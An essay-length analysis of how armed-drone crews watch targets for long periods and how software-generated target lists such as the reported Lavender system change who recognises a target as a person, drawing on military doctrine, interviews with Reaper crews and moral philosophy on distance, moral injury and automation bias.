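# Long observation by drone crews and quick review of machine-generated target lists

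## How a person becomes a target and who looks at them first

An armed drone carries cameras and missiles, and its crew flies it from the ground, often from another continent. The United States has used armed drones since the early 2000s to kill suspected militants in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and elsewhere. Crews have often watched a person for hours, days or weeks before firing, and some crew members have suffered afterwards as a result. Armed forces have since begun to use software that produces lists of people to attack. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly approved names from such a list within seconds.

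### The crew and the others who watch

Most of the American evidence concerns two aircraft, the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. The U.S. Air Force's official fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper*, lists a basic crew of a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and an enlisted sensor operator, who runs the cameras and guides the weapons. Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* adds a mission coordinator "when required". This person, usually called the mission intelligence coordinator, passes information between the crew and intelligence analysts elsewhere. A separate team near the battlefield handles take-off and landing, and the main crew flies the rest of the mission from the United States by satellite link.

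*Distance in War*, a study by Campo, an Air Force officer, describes the pilot and sensor operator sitting in front of several monitors that show the video, maps and the state of the aircraft, with nearly ten ways to communicate with the outside world. The study is based on interviews with more than a hundred Predator and Reaper aircrew who had killed. In a strike, the pilot gets the details of the target from the unit that wants the attack, plans the attack and obtains final permission. Meanwhile, the sensor operator keeps the camera on the area and looks for anyone or anything else the blast might hit. The pilot then moves the aircraft into position and releases the weapon. Both of them watch until impact, while the sensor operator keeps the camera on the target and guides the missile with a laser if it needs one.

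Reaper cameras work in colour, black and white and infrared, so the crew can follow people at night. Campo describes the pictures as remarkably clear, but the crew looks down from a great height and cannot hear what people on the ground say. The crew can see where a man goes and who visits him more easily than it can make out his face.

People outside the crew see the same pictures. An older U.S. Air Force fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper Unmanned Aircraft System*, lists providing real-time data to "commanders and intelligence specialists at all levels" as one of the aircraft's tasks. An analyst in one building may therefore be describing the scene while a commander in another decides what to do and the crew controls the weapon.

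Identification and recognition can both happen at these screens, and they are easy to confuse. Identification means correctly establishing who or what the target is. Recognition, as used here, means taking in that the target is a particular human being, in a way that can affect the decision to strike. An analyst can identify a man from his phone without recognizing him in this sense. A crew can also learn a man's daily habits and feel something about him while wrongly believing he is a militant.

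### Two decisions about one person

Somebody has to decide that a person may be attacked, and then somebody has to find, watch and strike that person. Different people usually do these jobs, sometimes months apart.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an American military manual, describes how a target first gets onto a list. Staff nominate a possible target, open an electronic folder on it and add intelligence until it qualifies as a candidate. A validation board or similar body then checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the candidate passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack it. Intelligence agencies can also vet a candidate before validation. The Joint Chiefs made vetting optional and advised against doing it for every target, because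 that would strain the agencies and take attention from the risky cases.

The second stage has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means determining the exact location and confirming the identification, and "target" covers choosing a weapon and deciding to attack. A drone crew does most of its work in this stage. For a target already on the list, these steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", according to the manual, but a commander can still change or cancel the attack because of what the crew sees.

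Sometimes a target appears during an operation, and a single aircraft with cameras and missiles carries out all the stages, including the search, the attack and the damage check. Much of the evidence that the person is a lawful target may then come from what the crew sees. The same is true of "signature strikes", in which suspicious patterns of behaviour lead forces to attack people whose names they do not know.

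For named individuals outside the main war zones, the division was sharper. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* reproduces a leaked Pentagon slide from May 2013 on American special operations in Yemen and Somalia. Intelligence staff built the case against a person and condensed it into a "baseball card", which went up through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs and the defence secretary to the president. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* says these cards displayed data on a person, including relationships and routines. Once the president approved, there was a 60-day window for the strike. The strike then needed the agreement of the regional command, the American ambassador and the CIA station chief. The host government was also supposed to approve it, and a single objection was meant to stop it.

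The president approved each target but, according to the slide, not each strike. The approving official could put a name on the list without having seen the person on video. Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail* shows a mock-up of the card and describes it as one of the last documents that official was likely to see. Officials were therefore deciding from summaries before the current generation of targeting software.

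The older system did have few targets and long preparation. At the end of June 2012 there were 16 authorised targets in Yemen and four in Somalia. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) reported that, under guidance the government released that year, officials had to review the case against each listed person every year. But a former senior special operations officer told The Intercept that analysts had to rebuild the case from the beginning if the 60 days ran out, and the outlet noted that this could create pressure to fire before time ran out.

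### A strike after months of watching

The strike that killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, in July 2022 was unusually slow and careful, at least by the government's account. According to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022), American officials had known for several years of a network they believed supported Zawahiri, and in 2022 they learned that his wife, his daughter and her children had moved into a house in Kabul. Intelligence from several sources then placed him there too.

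Over the next months, analysts built up a pattern of life, a record of a person's routines and contacts compiled from repeated surveillance. As far as they knew, Zawahiri never left the house, but he came out on the balcony several times for sustained periods. A second, independent team reviewed everything known about the occupants and tried to rule out every other explanation of who he was.

Government lawyers confirmed that Zawahiri was a lawful target because he still led al-Qaeda and supported its attacks. The harder work was probably establishing that he was the man on the balcony and finding a way to kill him without killing his family, which took months. The president studied a model of the house and asked about its building materials, lighting and layout. On 25 July he authorised a strike for whenever an opportunity came. Five days later a drone fired two Hellfire missiles at Zawahiri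 on the balcony. An official said that his relatives, who were elsewhere in the house, were unharmed.

The official credited "multiple, independent sources" and did not say how much of the watching was done by drone crews. A crew could have watched that balcony for a year and learned very little about whether the man standing there ran al-Qaeda. A long drone watch can reveal when someone is alone, or whether children live in the house, but it does not by itself settle who belongs on a list. The person who made the final decision had briefings and a model, and may not have done any of the watching himself.

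Observation time, which military writers call dwell time, is how long a crew watches a person before a strike. The Zawahiri case suggests that the number of hours is hard to interpret without knowing who was watching and what they could still change.

### A strike that begins with a software-generated name

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes or ranks targets or actions, while a person formally decides. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts these systems by function. Some organise and display past data, some make predictions, such as whether someone belongs to an armed group based on his contacts, and others recommend a course of action. One system may combine all three functions. Older systems follow fixed rules, such as a formula for an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer ones find statistical patterns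 in large amounts of data, and the user may have no good way to see why a particular name scored highly.

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has switched it on. The formal difference is large, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that both technologies affect the human role in targeting decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge its lawfulness themselves, whatever tools they use. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe the worry that these people become a "rubber stamp".

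Software also helped choose people during the drone wars. The American programme Skynet reportedly scored people in Pakistan on their phone records, travel and contacts to find likely couriers for terrorist groups. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that such scores were probably only one part of how targets were identified.

Israel's reported system worked on a much larger scale. Before the war that began in October 2023, the Israeli military had reserved this kind of assassination for senior Hamas operatives whom it had thoroughly assessed, according to Fortune (2024). *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that software called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including low-ranking ones. An officer then carried out a list review, which is a check of a software-nominated target before anyone approves the attack.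 One officer said this check took about 20 seconds and was mainly to make sure that the person was male. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked person and signalled when he had entered the family home, which aircraft then bombed.

In the formal process described by Andersin (2025) in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, the software makes a recommendation, an analyst reviews it and may send it on, and a commander makes the final decision. Andersin also warns that outsiders can hardly verify the reporting. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and calls Lavender "simply a database", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

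If the officers' account is right, the software saved time mainly at the first stage. Analysts had taken a long time to build a case against each person, and the software now supplied names without that work. A 2021 book, which Abraham attributes to the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a "human bottleneck" in both locating targets and approving them. The tracking system also saved time at the second stage, because an alert that a man has come home partly replaces a crew watching his door. Software can also do part of the looking, as in Project Maven, an American programme that applies it to drone video.

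But a drone crew may still watch a target before releasing a weapon, even after a quick list review. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story about technology that the group says armies already use, software links a phone to a man called Christo. It scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, just enough to classify him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. Command sends a surveillance drone only after this review, and its video shows four people loading trucks.

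The story also shows why watching people at that point, before the strike, may be a weaker check. The analyst already believes that Christo is a combatant, and the software has labelled the four figures as men of military age, so whoever is watching has more or less been given the conclusion. Airwars uses the scene to illustrate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequately checking it against other evidence.

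### Moral injury and post-traumatic stress

Much of what researchers know about drone crews concerns their distress after strikes, which should be separated into two kinds. The first is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a psychiatric diagnosis that requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by lasting symptoms: intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders, more negative moods and beliefs, and constant alarm. Under the American diagnostic manual, exposure through a screen can count if it is part of the person's work, so drone crew members can qualify for the diagnosis without having been in danger.

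Moral injury is lasting harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's deep moral beliefs. It is not a psychiatric diagnosis. It typically involves guilt, shame and a sense of betrayal by those in charge. A sensor operator who has guided a missile into the wrong house might have nightmares and jump at loud noises, which are symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Another might sleep well but no longer think of himself as a decent man, which is closer to moral injury. Some people have both conditions.

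Counts of PTSD are a poor measure of moral injury. Campo cites a 2014 Air Force study in which 4.3 per cent of drone operators had moderate to extreme PTSD symptoms, but this figure doesn't show how many believed they had done wrong. An earlier Air Force study found emotional exhaustion in 14 to 26 per cent of aircrew, mostly because of shift work and long hours. Even clear moral injury would be weak evidence of recognition before a strike, since a person may only realise what he has done when he sees the body.

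Approving people from a machine-generated list may remove a recognition of the target as a human being that earlier remote killing had kept. This can be true only if drone crews recognized their targets as human beings early enough to affect a strike, and if the newer process leaves nobody else in a position to do so.

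## Theories of how watching produces recognition and why it might matter

The case that list review loses something of value has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a crew watches a person for a long time before a strike, its members tend to recognize him as a particular human being, early enough to affect the strike.
2. Recognition of this kind has moral worth.
3. Under list review, nobody who can still affect the strike watches the target in this way.
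4. So a move from long watching to list review removes something of moral worth.

The conclusion follows, but somebody could accept it and still prefer list review, for example because it protects soldiers or because good software picks out fewer civilians. The third premise also fails if a drone crew watches the target after an officer has approved the name. Most of the theoretical writing is about the other two premises, the psychological claim that watching produces recognition and the moral claim that recognition is worth something. People who accept the moral claim give quite different reasons for it.

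### Identification, recognition, holding fire and distress

In *Avengers in Wrath* (2017), Dave Blair, who flew Predators, and Karen House, who counselled drone crews, describe a strike on a man they call a notorious terrorist facilitator. The pilot, who was also a parent, waited for hours until the man had walked far enough from his child, and then killed the man. The child came back and began to arrange the pieces of his father's body into a human shape. The pilot asked for another crew to take over.

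If the intelligence was right, the identification was correct. The pilot had probably also recognized the man, at least as somebody's father. He held fire for hours for the child's sake, but nothing in the account suggests he doubted whether to kill the father. His distress followed what he saw afterwards. Arguments about drones often treat evidence for one of these things, whether correct identification, recognition, restraint or distress, as evidence for the others.

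An armed force can misidentify someone however much data it collects. Chamayou (2015), in *Theorizing the Drone*, recounts an American strike in Afghanistan in September 2010 that killed Zabet Amanullah, a civilian campaigning in an election, and nine other people, not the Taliban leader it had supposedly killed. Analysts had relied on SIM card tracking, intercepted calls and charts of who phoned whom.

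Recognition can also occur without anyone holding fire. Fitzsimmons and Sangha, in *Killing in High Definition*, quote a member of the U.S. Air Force on an operation that followed a bomb-maker for several weeks. The crews watched him eat lunch, play football with his two daughters, sleep, and get up at night to build weapons. Operators thought about the daughters, but they were still watching him in order to kill him. Conversely, a crew may hold fire because a lawyer objects or a bus drives past, without having thought of the target as a person.

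Distress is the hardest of the four to interpret because much of it comes from the aftermath. In October 2001, Scott Swanson fired a missile from a drone over Afghanistan, which Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* calls the first intercontinental air strike by an armed drone. Thirteen years later he still remembered a body flung across the screen. We can't tell from that memory whether he had regarded the man as a particular person before he fired.

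Published accounts often fail to separate watching people before a strike from seeing its aftermath. Seeing the dead may make someone more careful next time, or drive him out of the job, but it cannot affect the strike that has just happened. *Drones, information technology, and distance* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) reproduces an interview in which a CIA drone operator spoke of watching men play with their children and then watching women mourn after the strike. Only his memory of the men with their children supports the first premise.

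### Grossman on distance and the resistance to killing

Dave Grossman, a retired American lieutenant colonel who writes about the psychology of killing, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that people have a strong resistance to killing one another and that distance weakens it. He arranged ways of killing on a scale, from soldiers who use their hands, a knife or a bayonet to bomber crews and artillery teams who cannot see the people they kill. In his account, killing is harder and leaves more trauma the nearer the victim is.

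Grossman argued that distance makes denial easier. At close range, a soldier can see whether his opponent is young or old, frightened or angry, and finds it hard to deny that the man resembles himself. He also knows for certain that he is doing the killing. Bomber crews in the Second World War understood intellectually what their bombs did to people, but Grossman thought the height let them deny it emotionally. His account also included other factors, such as orders, group pressure and the killer's temperament.

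If distance means only miles, the drone should make killing easier than any earlier weapon. The philosopher Jai Galliott drew that conclusion and added a "drone range" to the scale, beyond bombers and artillery. Enemark objects that Grossman's theory holds only where being farther away means seeing less. Grossman himself noted that killing from behind is easier even at arm's length because the killer does not see the face, which supports Enemark's objection.

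Coeckelbergh's position lies between these two. He argues that a screen can turn an opponent into data, so that the crew sees him as a target from the start. But drone crews spend most of their time watching, and people who watch somebody for long enough begin to make up stories about his life. Coeckelbergh calls the result "empathic bridging". He relied on press interviews with pilots and said that the subject needed proper fieldwork. He also conceded that the bridging does not seem to stop operators from killing.

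A year later, Coeckelbergh (2014) wrote in *War from a Distance* that operators who had watched their targets might no longer see them as "merely names on a list", but as fathers and husbands. This is roughly the first premise. The worry about list review is that reviewers will again see the same people only as names.

### Blair and House's curve

Blair and House accept most of Grossman's theory but replace physical distance with cognitive distance. They use "cognitive combat intimacy" to mean a one-sided attachment to a target, which they say depends on sensor resolution (how clearly the crew can see the target) and observation time. In their account, a clear picture leads the crew to see the target as a person, and time lets them absorb that knowledge.

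On this model, a hand-to-hand fighter sees the enemy at extremely high resolution for a short time, while an artillery team firing at map squares has little resolution or viewing time. A Reaper crew is most like a sniper, who may also study one man at length through a lens. A drone crew thousands of miles away can therefore be more attached to its target than many soldiers who are physically closer to theirs.

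Part of the attachment comes from the work itself, because a sensor operator has to imagine being the target to predict what he will do. While guiding a missile, for example, the operator may think that in the target's place he would start running when he heard it, and shift the crosshairs to allow for that. Blair and House call this "hunter's empathy".

Blair and House found that the better crews knew certain targets, the less the strikes troubled them, although the model so far implies that more watching should make a strike more traumatic. To explain this, they distinguish two kinds of enemy. A "tragic" enemy, such as a soldier who answers his country's call, fights for reasons anyone could understand. A "malicious" enemy commits atrocities and will commit more if nobody stops him. Their main example is Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. As a crew gets closer to a tragic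 enemy, the potential for moral trauma rises steadily, but with a malicious enemy it rises to a peak and then falls. Blair and House divide the curve for malicious enemies into four zones.

The zone of moral abstraction, on the far left, includes crews who launch Tomahawk cruise missiles at a map grid or drop bombs from high altitude. They know almost nothing about the people below and must deliberately think about the deaths to feel anything. Their immediate risk of trauma is low. Many outsiders place drone crews in this zone, but Blair and House reject that view.

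The risk of moral injury is highest in the next zone, which they call "Just Killing". The crew can clearly see on camera that the target is a human being, but lacks the information to make moral sense of the order to kill him. Strikes in defence of troops under fire rarely fall in this zone, because the reason for firing is plain, but they can when the crew feels no bond with the force it is protecting.

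In the "Just Kill" zone, the crew knows what the target has done and has had time to think about it. Its members can then agree with the strike rather than merely carry it out. This makes trauma less likely, so Blair and House want commanders to keep crews in this zone by giving them more information, rest and training in moral reasoning.

Moral exhaustion is on the far right. Crews have lived with killing for so long that their emotional highs and lows have almost disappeared. They may seem fine after a strike, but Blair and House think the long-term danger is greatest here, because people who can no longer connect with a target may lose the ability to connect with anyone.

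This last zone does not really belong on the same axis as the others. The first three describe how much a crew knows about one target, whereas exhaustion builds up over years of strikes on many people. Blair and House based their curve on experience with the squadrons rather than on measurements. The curve is a useful hypothesis from people who knew the work well but had an interest in showing that crews could do it with a clear conscience.

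A further difficulty is that crews learn of a target's malice mostly from briefings, because a camera can show a man shopping, praying and playing with his children but will seldom show that he ordered a massacre. Blair and House say that squadron staff explained the campaign to crews and described the people in it. If a briefing is wrong, a crew that believes it will be just as well protected from distress.

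### Why distress is a poor measure of recognition

On Blair and House's curve, a crew may show little distress because it saw nobody, as with the cruise missile, because it watched a man for weeks and concluded that he had to die, or because it is exhausted. Only the first crew clearly failed to recognize its target, and researchers could not distinguish it from the other two with a questionnaire about symptoms.

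High distress is almost as ambiguous, since it may come from the aftermath. *Theory of the drone 9*, a post on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, also cautions about how the idea of the traumatized operator spread. Chamayou traced it to an Associated Press report of August 2008, after which similar stories circulated widely.

The theory is hard to test because it predicts that more watching increases distress over tragic enemies but eventually reduces it over malicious ones. A study that mixed the two might find no overall effect, so Campo's finding of no link between tracking time and crews' reactions neither refutes nor supports the theory. To test it, researchers would need to record what each crew believed about each target before the strike and whether anyone questioned the order.

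### What recognition might be worth

One reason to value recognition is that it may lead people to hold fire. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Coeckelbergh's concession gives some reason to doubt it. Other reasons to value recognition would hold even if it never saved anyone.

In *War and Massacre*, published while the United States was bombing villages in Vietnam, Nagel (1972) argued that hostility is a relation between persons, so whatever an attacker does to somebody must be justified by something about that person. A soldier who machine-guns a man throwing grenades at him meets this condition because he is responding to the threat the man poses, but he would not meet it by shooting the man's wife and children to distract him. Nagel tried to explain the difference by asking what the attacker could say to the victim. A soldier could tell an enemy, "It's either you or me." Nobody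 could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender. Without a justification that concerns the victim, Nagel wrote, the attack becomes a "purely bureaucratic operation".

This phrase seems to fit list review well, but Nagel's argument only partly supports the numbered argument. Nagel required an attacker to have a reason that concerns this particular person. He did not require the attacker to watch anybody for hours or to feel anything about him, and the machine-gunner may have seen his opponent for two seconds. The Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male hardly had such a reason of his own, though he may have trusted that the software had found one. Another officer could meet Nagel's condition by studying a good file for a day, without seeing any video. By contrast, a crew in Blair and House's "Just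 Killing" zone has watched a person for days but could not tell him why he has to die.

Nagel admitted that his suggestion needed much more development. He noted that a utilitarian could also address the victims and would say that the overall results justified their deaths. He replied that doing something terrible to a person creates a special relation to him, which the attacker may have to defend to him in particular. There is little else in the argument to persuade readers who don't share that intuition.

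In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz look at the whole organisation that does the killing. They write about autonomous weapons and object to violence organised around classification, calculation and efficiency. They borrow three ideas from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how moral restraint breaks down. Under "authorization", people defer to a legitimate authority and stop relying on their own judgment. "Routinization" divides killing into procedural tasks, leaving few moments at which anyone has to ask whether it is right. "Dehumanization" puts the victims outside ordinary morality and also reduces the killers to parts of a process. Renic and Schwarz think AI strengthens all three, because operators defer to software they cannot properly check, act within seconds and see the target as a pattern in data.

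Schwarz has since extended the argument to software that nominates targets. In Tank's *Elke Schwarz*, she names Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" and says such systems push human agency aside in favour of speed and scale. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses Kelman's terms to explain "moral deskilling", the idea that people lose the capacity for moral judgment when they stop exercising it.

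Much of Renic and Schwarz's evidence is historical. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting enemy dead, which encouraged soldiers to define the enemy loosely and kill as many as they could. The example shows that an impersonal system can produce cruelty, but it also suggests that seeing the victim is a limited restraint, since many of the soldiers who killed Vietnamese civilians did so at close range.

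Renic and Schwarz also use the American drone programme as an example of dehumanization. They quote an intelligence source who said that people in special operations stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector". In a note they add that this happened mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts of drone crews describe intimacy and strain. If so, crews sometimes recognized the people they watched, while officials did not. Software that speeds up the choice of targets may then remove little recognition, because there was little at that stage already. More would be lost if the software also replaced the crew's watch before the strike.

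Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, objects that autonomous weapons do not decide anything and merely carry out rules that people have programmed into them. Schwarz and Renic replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). Heller's point does little to defend list review, where an officer formally decides but may not have enough time or information to make a meaningful decision.

Enemark focuses on the people who kill. The usual principles of just war forbid an attacker to deliberately target civilians or cause them excessive harm. An operator can follow both principles and still judge that he has done something wrong. Enemark suggests three reasons this might happen to drone crews in particular. They kill without risking their own lives, they go home every day to a society that forbids killing, and they see the target's ordinary life through their cameras. He compares the last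 reason to the philosopher Michael Walzer's example of a First World War sniper who was reluctant to shoot a German soldier taking a bath.

Enemark argues that if operators risk moral injury, governments have another reason to restrict drone strikes. They might, for example, forbid any that are not immediately necessary to defend troops on the ground. Blair and House start from much the same observation but recommend telling crews more about their targets so that the crews can agree with the killing.

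Enemark set out to draw attention to the risk of moral injury and did not try to measure it. His argument also depends on a link between wrongful strikes and operators' suffering, which may not last. An operator's guilt can be a sign that something was wrong with a strike, but it is unreliable, since people sometimes torment themselves over justified acts and feel nothing after terrible ones. And if the reason for restraint is that operators suffer, that reason disappears once a machine ends their suffering.

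### Watching as hunting, and loyalty to troops on the ground

Chamayou rejects the idea that watching humanises. In his account, the drone programme uses surveillance to produce targets. Analysts add to a person's pattern of life until the file is detailed enough to become "a death warrant". *Hellfire from Paradise Ranch* summarises his model of drone war as manhunting. Chamayou says that combat becomes slaughter because the hunted man cannot strike back.

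Blair and House's own evidence partly supports this objection. The sensor operator they describe imagines himself in the target's place in order to hit him. Such empathy is a skill, and a hunter can have it without valuing the animal's life. An operator who correctly predicts which way a man will run has understood him in one sense, but may not have recognized him as someone whose humanity could count against the strike.

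But the objection does not show that recognition was absent. The people watching the bomb-maker were hunting him, and they also thought about his daughters. Chamayou does establish that watching does not inherently tend to save the person watched, and that it can mislead. He describes an American strike in March 2011 on men who had gathered at Datta Khel in Pakistan to settle a local dispute. From the air they looked like militants. The strike killed between 19 and 30 civilians, by the estimates he cites.

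Derek Gregory raises a different objection, arguing that drone crews feel close mainly to the soldiers they are protecting and much less to the people under the camera. The equipment contributes to this, because a crew supporting troops in combat can hear their voices and often the gunfire behind them, but hears nothing from the Afghans on the screen. Blair and House say that crews sometimes meet the soldiers they have saved, and Enemark cites Peter Lee's interviews, in which some operators put protecting allied troops above killing the enemy. That loyalty might lead a crew to see a group of travellers as a threat when a neutral observer would not.

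Gregory's point is strongest when troops are under fire and the crew has had little time to watch anybody. It is weaker when a crew has tracked a man for weeks far from any battle, although loyalty matters there too. Blair and House describe crews who thought of hostages and future victims while they followed a target. In both cases, a crew may recognize the man they are watching and still fire because they put someone else's safety first.

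### Dispassion and the relief of operators

Some writers think less feeling in war would be good. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers because they would not become frightened or angry, or seek revenge. Article 36, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, quotes a summary of this view in *War criminality* (2022) to dispute it.

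Arkin starts from the fact that soldiers have committed many atrocities out of rage, which Renic and Schwarz accept. They also cite research which found that mistaken identification by humans led to nearly half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan. Recognition may also add to anger. Blair and House ask readers to imagine tracking a man who has abused a hostage they had spent months preparing to rescue, and say that the strike would be "undeniably personal".

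The argument is incomplete as a defence of list review, though, because drone crews are already safe from the people they watch. Enemark describes a view of them as calm and careful decision-makers, and the political theorist Marcus Schulzke has argued that armed forces can impose stricter rules on them because they never need to fire in self-defence. So operators can be calm without giving up close watching. Software that draws up lists doesn't guarantee calm either. The officer who approves the names may still be vengeful, and so may the commander who sets the score at which a person becomes a target.

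Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, argue that autonomous weapons could relieve soldiers of the burden of killing and so spare them moral injury. This would be a real gain. It is very hard to see why a sensor operator should have nightmares for the sake of a philosophical point, especially if his distress began after the missile landed, too late to help the target.

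The gain still does not answer the numbered argument, which is about what the attacker takes in before the strike. Blair and House care about operators but reject blurring the picture to help them. They write that it would make crews less effective and would be a dishonest way to deal with the gravity of what they do. If they are right that information and time to think can reduce trauma, some of the relief is available without removing anyone from the screen. But this applies only where the truth about the target would justify killing him, because an operator who learns that the man was harmless should not feel better.

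### Older long-range weapons

The numbered argument describes a move away from long watching, but most remote killing has never involved any. Galliott points out in *War 2.0* that armies were using bows, cannon and firearms to keep their distance from enemies centuries before aircraft. Geographical Imaginations' *Ideology of the drone* reports a similar argument by the French scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer that modern war is a history of killing from ever greater distances, so if distance is a moral buffer, drones did not create it.

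The bombing campaigns of the Second World War are the clearest case of killing people without watching them. Fitzsimmons and Sangha quote J. Douglas Harvey, a bomber pilot who attacked German cities, as saying that he could not visualise the deaths his bombs caused and felt no guilt. William Parsons, who armed the Hiroshima bomb in flight, said he had felt "no particular emotion" about what was coming. An artillery team firing at a map square, or a ship's crew launching a cruise missile, is in much the same position. A quick list review at least concerns a named individual, whereas the wartime bombing did not involve considering victims individually.

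According to Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 12*, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that drones could be a great moral improvement on the aerial bombardments of the past, and Chamayou dismissed the comparison as misleading. Almost any weapon looks humane beside the firebombing of a city, so it is more useful to compare a new weapon with whatever would otherwise have done the same job. An army loses no recognition when software chooses targets it would once have shelled by map reference, because its gunners never had any, but it may lose some when the software replaces weeks of watching one man's house.

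The history is also a problem for some of the critics. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, ask whether the usual moral objections to autonomous weapons apply equally to long-range weapons that humans guide. A critic who condemns list review because the officer never sees the target's face has to say whether the same objection applies to artillery. The critic could reply that artillery was always worse than people admitted, which is more or less what Nagel thought about the bombing of cities.

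Before drones, the best evidence for recognition at a distance came from snipers. Frank Percy Crozier, a former sniper, wrote in 1937 that telescopic sights had brought his victims almost within reach of a handshake. He felt guilty about killing men who were not threatening him at that moment, and he gave up sniping. Seeing his targets clearly led him to stop, but he also had to be free to stop. Blair and House say that the decision to authorise a drone strike is made well above the crew.

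The drone therefore restored for some crews the view of the victim that bombers and artillery had taken away. This varied even within the drone programme. Blair and House report that crews in the campaign against the Islamic State moved between several targets in a week, had trouble remembering who was who, and in some cases could not remember everyone they had killed.

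## What drone crews say in interviews

Most of the evidence that watching leads to recognition comes from interviews with crews. Interviews can show that a crew member recognized a target before a strike and what that felt like, but not how often this happens, because the people who agree to talk are not a random sample. They are also weak evidence that the length of the watch caused the recognition. Crews who follow a man for weeks also see him clearly, see his family, and often keep the drone overhead after he is dead, and any of these might explain what they feel. Interviews with people who see their targets closely but briefly help separate these explanations.

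### British Reaper crews

The fullest interviews are with the two Royal Air Force (RAF) Reaper squadrons, one based in Nevada and the other in Lincolnshire. *The Distance Paradox* (2018), by Peter Lee, an ethicist at the University of Portsmouth, draws on 90 interviews with 45 serving crew members, 21 former ones and 24 spouses and partners. Lee also observed both squadrons and sat behind crews during missions. On one mission, a sensor operator guided a missile onto an Islamic State fighter riding a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the missile's half-minute flight, then said his heart was beating out of his chest.

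Lee's title refers to the same paradox that Blair and House describe, that drone crews have a close view from a great distance. He writes that at maximum camera resolution, the view is not much different from that of First World War pilots, who fought at about 100 yards. James McCudden, a British pilot, shot down a German two-seater from about that distance in January 1918. But McCudden saw an aircraft and wrote about its wreckage rather than the men inside, while a Reaper crew may see a man walking around his own yard.

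One Reaper pilot, who had flown fast jets, told Lee that a crew might watch a target for weeks. They would learn when he ate and drove to the mosque, and see him play with his children and help his wife around the compound. After the strike the aircraft stayed, and the crew watched the family react when people brought the body home. The pilot remembered someone falling to the floor and sobbing so hard that they convulsed.

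The first half of this account is good evidence of recognition before a strike, but the most painful detail comes from the aftermath. The pilot was also describing what crews generally saw, and he did not say that knowing about the children made anyone hesitate to kill their father. He said the daily routine mattered to the forces on the ground, presumably because it would help them find the man.

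Two of Lee's interviewees did stop, after independently reaching a point where they could no longer kill anyone, even an enemy fighter whom the crew had positively identified and had permission to strike. One was a sensor operator whom Lee calls Jake. His crew could lawfully kill either of two men but could not hit both with the same weapon. Jake asked himself what right he had to decide which of them would live for another sixty years and have children and grandchildren.

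Recognition clearly bore on a decision to strike here. But Lee does not say that Jake had watched either man for long, and having to choose between them may have affected him more than anything he had learned about them. Lee gave a different emphasis in an interview with Brookman-Byrne (2020), *‘There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies’*, where he said that Jake could not carry out lethal strikes again after his first shot blew off a Taliban fighter's lower leg. Lee also quotes Jake as hating that he now seemed able to live with having killed people. These accounts are hard to reconcile. People who explain their decisions years later often make them sound tidier than they were, and Jake may not know himself which moment mattered most.

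At the other extreme, a very experienced crew member told Lee that he was "absolutely cold" when he struck a human target and that his heart rate barely changed. Lee could not tell whether the man lacked empathy by nature or had learned to switch it off. He thinks both extremes are rare and that a person's capacity for empathy explains part of the difference in how crew members react. If he is right, two people could watch the same man for the same number of weeks and react in opposite ways.

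Lee suggests that moral injury is most likely when crew members are powerless to stop a terrible act, see something that grievously violates their beliefs (such as a beheading), or harm a civilian by accident. An example of the first is a pilot who was watching over soldiers when a bomb hidden under a puddle destroyed their vehicle. For the last, Lee describes Jamie, a mission intelligence coordinator whose crew attacked a Taliban vehicle full of explosives in 2011 and killed four civilians. The crew stayed for hours and watched people remove the bodies.

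None of these situations requires having watched a lawful target for a long time. Lee's example of the second comes closest. It describes Jake's moral distress at killing people he was allowed to kill, but Lee does not connect this distress to weeks of watching. Some crew members were also troubled by strikes that did not happen. One described adrenaline building up with nowhere to go when civilians were too close, and worrying that someone left alive might go on to kill people.

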